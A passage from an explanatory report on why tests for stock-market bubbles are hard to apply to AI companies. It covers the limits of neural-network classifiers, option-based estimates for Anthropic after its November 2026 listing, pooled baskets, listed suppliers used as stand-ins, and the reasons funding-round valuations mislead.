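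The probabilities also depend on the simulated shares used for training. Half of them had a bubble, so the network in effect starts from a 50% chance of one. Starting from 10% instead would turn the 95.2% into about 69%. The network was right 95% to 99.7% of the time when Biagini and colleagues tested it on the kind of price model it had trained on, but 50% to 93% of the time when they tested it on a different kind. In the 50% case, it classified every share as bubble-free. Training on a mixture of models helped, but no real share follows any of them exactly.

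The Nvidia readings stop in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so they give no information about the current boom.

#### Options on Anthropic

US exchanges planned to start trading options on Anthropic on 23 November, two trading days after it listed (Bulusu, 2026, *US venues to roll out Anthropic options*). An analyst could therefore estimate a bubble from those options. But Fusari and colleagues' threshold needs 180 trading days of earlier estimates, which Anthropic will not have until mid-August 2027. Until then, an analyst cannot tell from Anthropic's own data whether a positive estimate is larger than the usual noise. An analyst could use the noise level from an older company, but options on a new listing may be noisier.

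Fusari and colleagues also assume that anyone can sell the share short, which means borrowing and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. Shares in a new listing can be hard to borrow. Traders who expect a fall may then buy puts instead, which raises the price of puts. A model fitted to those higher prices would overvalue the calls, and the bubble would seem smaller than it is.

Lai (2026), in *Hypercall launches 24/7 Anthropic-linked options market*, reported on 9 November that an options market linked to Anthropic had opened before the company listed. It offered both calls and puts, but traders could not yet buy the shares on an exchange to correct a mismatch between their prices, so such a mismatch is not evidence of a bubble.

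### Pooling firms and testing a basket

Another way to get more data is to test several companies together. Sarkar and Wells mention methods for detecting a common bubble in many price series. Pooling assumes that the companies share a bubble, or at least that their prices grow in a similar way. It works best when each company adds independent information, but AI stocks tend to move together, so twelve of them may provide less information than two independent ones.

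Pooling also can't reveal anything specific to the newly listed firm. If an analyst combines 11 days of Anthropic prices with ten years of Nvidia and Microsoft prices, nearly all of the evidence concerns Nvidia and Microsoft. A positive result would apply to Anthropic only if the company resembles those two, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

An index of AI shares has a long price history, and new companies can join it. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026). But a bubble in one company barely shows in an index. Fusari and colleagues give this as the reason they found fewer and smaller bubbles in the indexes than in Amazon and Facebook.

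The choice of companies can also create a false signal. Suppose that 100 shares follow random walks with no upward trend and a volatility of 30% a year. After three years, the best seven will typically have risen to about 2.7 times their starting price by luck alone. A basket of today's AI winners, traced back to 2022, has the same selection bias even if some of the gains were deserved. The analyst has to choose the basket by a rule available at the start, such as the industry classification that Greenwood and colleagues used. Under such a rule, a new company counts towards its industry's run-up from its first month, so the analyst can apply the record of past crashes to the industry, though not to the company itself.

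### Listed suppliers and customers as stand-ins

Investors who can't buy a private company often buy listed companies that depend on it. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Sees AI Bubble Coming* (December 2025) described a network of companies exposed to OpenAI and worsening sentiment towards them. Using one of them as a stand-in for OpenAI assumes that its price responds to the same news as OpenAI's would, in the same direction and by a known amount.

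Anthropic's first weeks of trading allow a rough check on using chipmakers' shares as a stand-in for an AI developer's. On the morning of 2 December, Anthropic was up 5.7% while its supplier AMD was up 2.5% and its partner Nvidia was down 1.4%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). On the morning of 4 December, 每日经济新闻 reported that Anthropic was up 2.4%, at a record of about $124, while an index of US chip companies was down about 6%. That sell-off followed the reports about OpenAI's revenue. Bad news about one AI developer may help its rival while hurting the chipmaker that supplies both. Two mornings are very little evidence, but they show that a chipmaker's shares can move in the opposite direction to those of the developer they stand in for.

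A stand-in can also trade at a premium because investors have no other way to buy into the private company. *When games meet reality* (2012) studied Zynga, whose games ran on Facebook. When Facebook listed on 18 May 2012, Zynga fell 13% and the Chinese social network Renren fell 21%. The study suggests that Zynga failed to recover because investors no longer needed it as a "proxy" for Facebook. If so, part of Zynga's earlier price reflected the shortage of Facebook shares, and a bubble test on Zynga would have picked up that shortage as well as any overpricing of Facebook.

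### Why a funding round is not a market price

Private companies do have published valuations. When investors buy new shares in a funding round, the company multiplies the price per share by its total number of shares and announces the result. These figures are poorly suited to bubble tests for three reasons.

A private company that raises money every nine months has five valuations in three years, while a listed company has about 750 daily prices. In *Sizing up the LinkedIn bubble*, Barr (2011) reports that LinkedIn's value rose 19-fold in just over two years, from $2.32 a share to an expected offer price above $40. Two prices aren't enough to tell whether growth was steady or accelerating, which is the difference that explosive-price tests and the LPPLS model are designed to detect.

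A company can delay a funding round until investors will pay more. Rises in its value are therefore more likely than falls to appear in its valuations, so they look smoother and more bubble-like than a daily price would.

**Special share terms.** Investors in a funding round usually get preferred shares with protections that founders' and employees' shares lack. For example, if a company has an equal chance of being worth $18 billion or $2 billion, its fair value is $10 billion. An investor buys 10% of the shares, with the right to get back at least $1 billion. The investor receives $1.8 billion in the good case and $1 billion in the bad one, an average of $1.4 billion. If the investor pays $1.4 billion, the announced valuation is $14 billion, 40% more than the company is worth.

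Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in a 2020 study of 135 US private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They used the share terms in legal filings to value each class of share separately. Reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than 100% above it. Ordinary shares, which lack the protections, were overvalued by 56%. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

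This overstatement can look like a bubble, but it is not one, because the investors may have paid a fair price for their protected shares. If a company gives investors more generous terms in each round, its announced valuation can accelerate while its fair value grows steadily. An analyst who knows the terms can correct for them, but companies do not always publish them.

Private prices can also be too low. LinkedIn shares traded at $35 on private markets two months before they opened at $83 on the stock exchange, according to CIO Insight's *LinkedIn IPO Could Mean Another Dot-Com Bubble* (2011). Either the private buyers paid too little or the public buyers paid too much, and the two prices alone aren't enough to tell which.

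### Which AI firms can be diagnosed in December 2026

| Company | LPPLS model | Explosive-price test | Volatility test | Option-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnificent Seven, Broadcom, TSMC, ASML, Micron, Palantir | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX, listed June 2026 | Only with short periods | Only with about six months of prices | Yes | Yes, but with too few past estimates to judge the noise |
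| Anthropic, listed 19 November 2026 | From 18 February 2027 | A year of prices by November 2027, still a weak test | Yes | Yes, with a noise threshold from about mid-August 2027 |
| Private AI companies | No | No | No | No |

"Yes" means only that an analyst has enough data to run the method. SpaceX, which also develops AI, has enough daily prices to fill the PSY test's minimum window of about 21 observations. But six months of prices is a short record for telling a bubble from ordinary swings, for the same reason as with Anthropic.

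The published studies that test AI shares for explosive prices cover only the first row. The most recently listed company in them is Palantir, which went public in September 2020 and had more than a year of prices before the period that Sarkar and Wells tested for an AI bubble.
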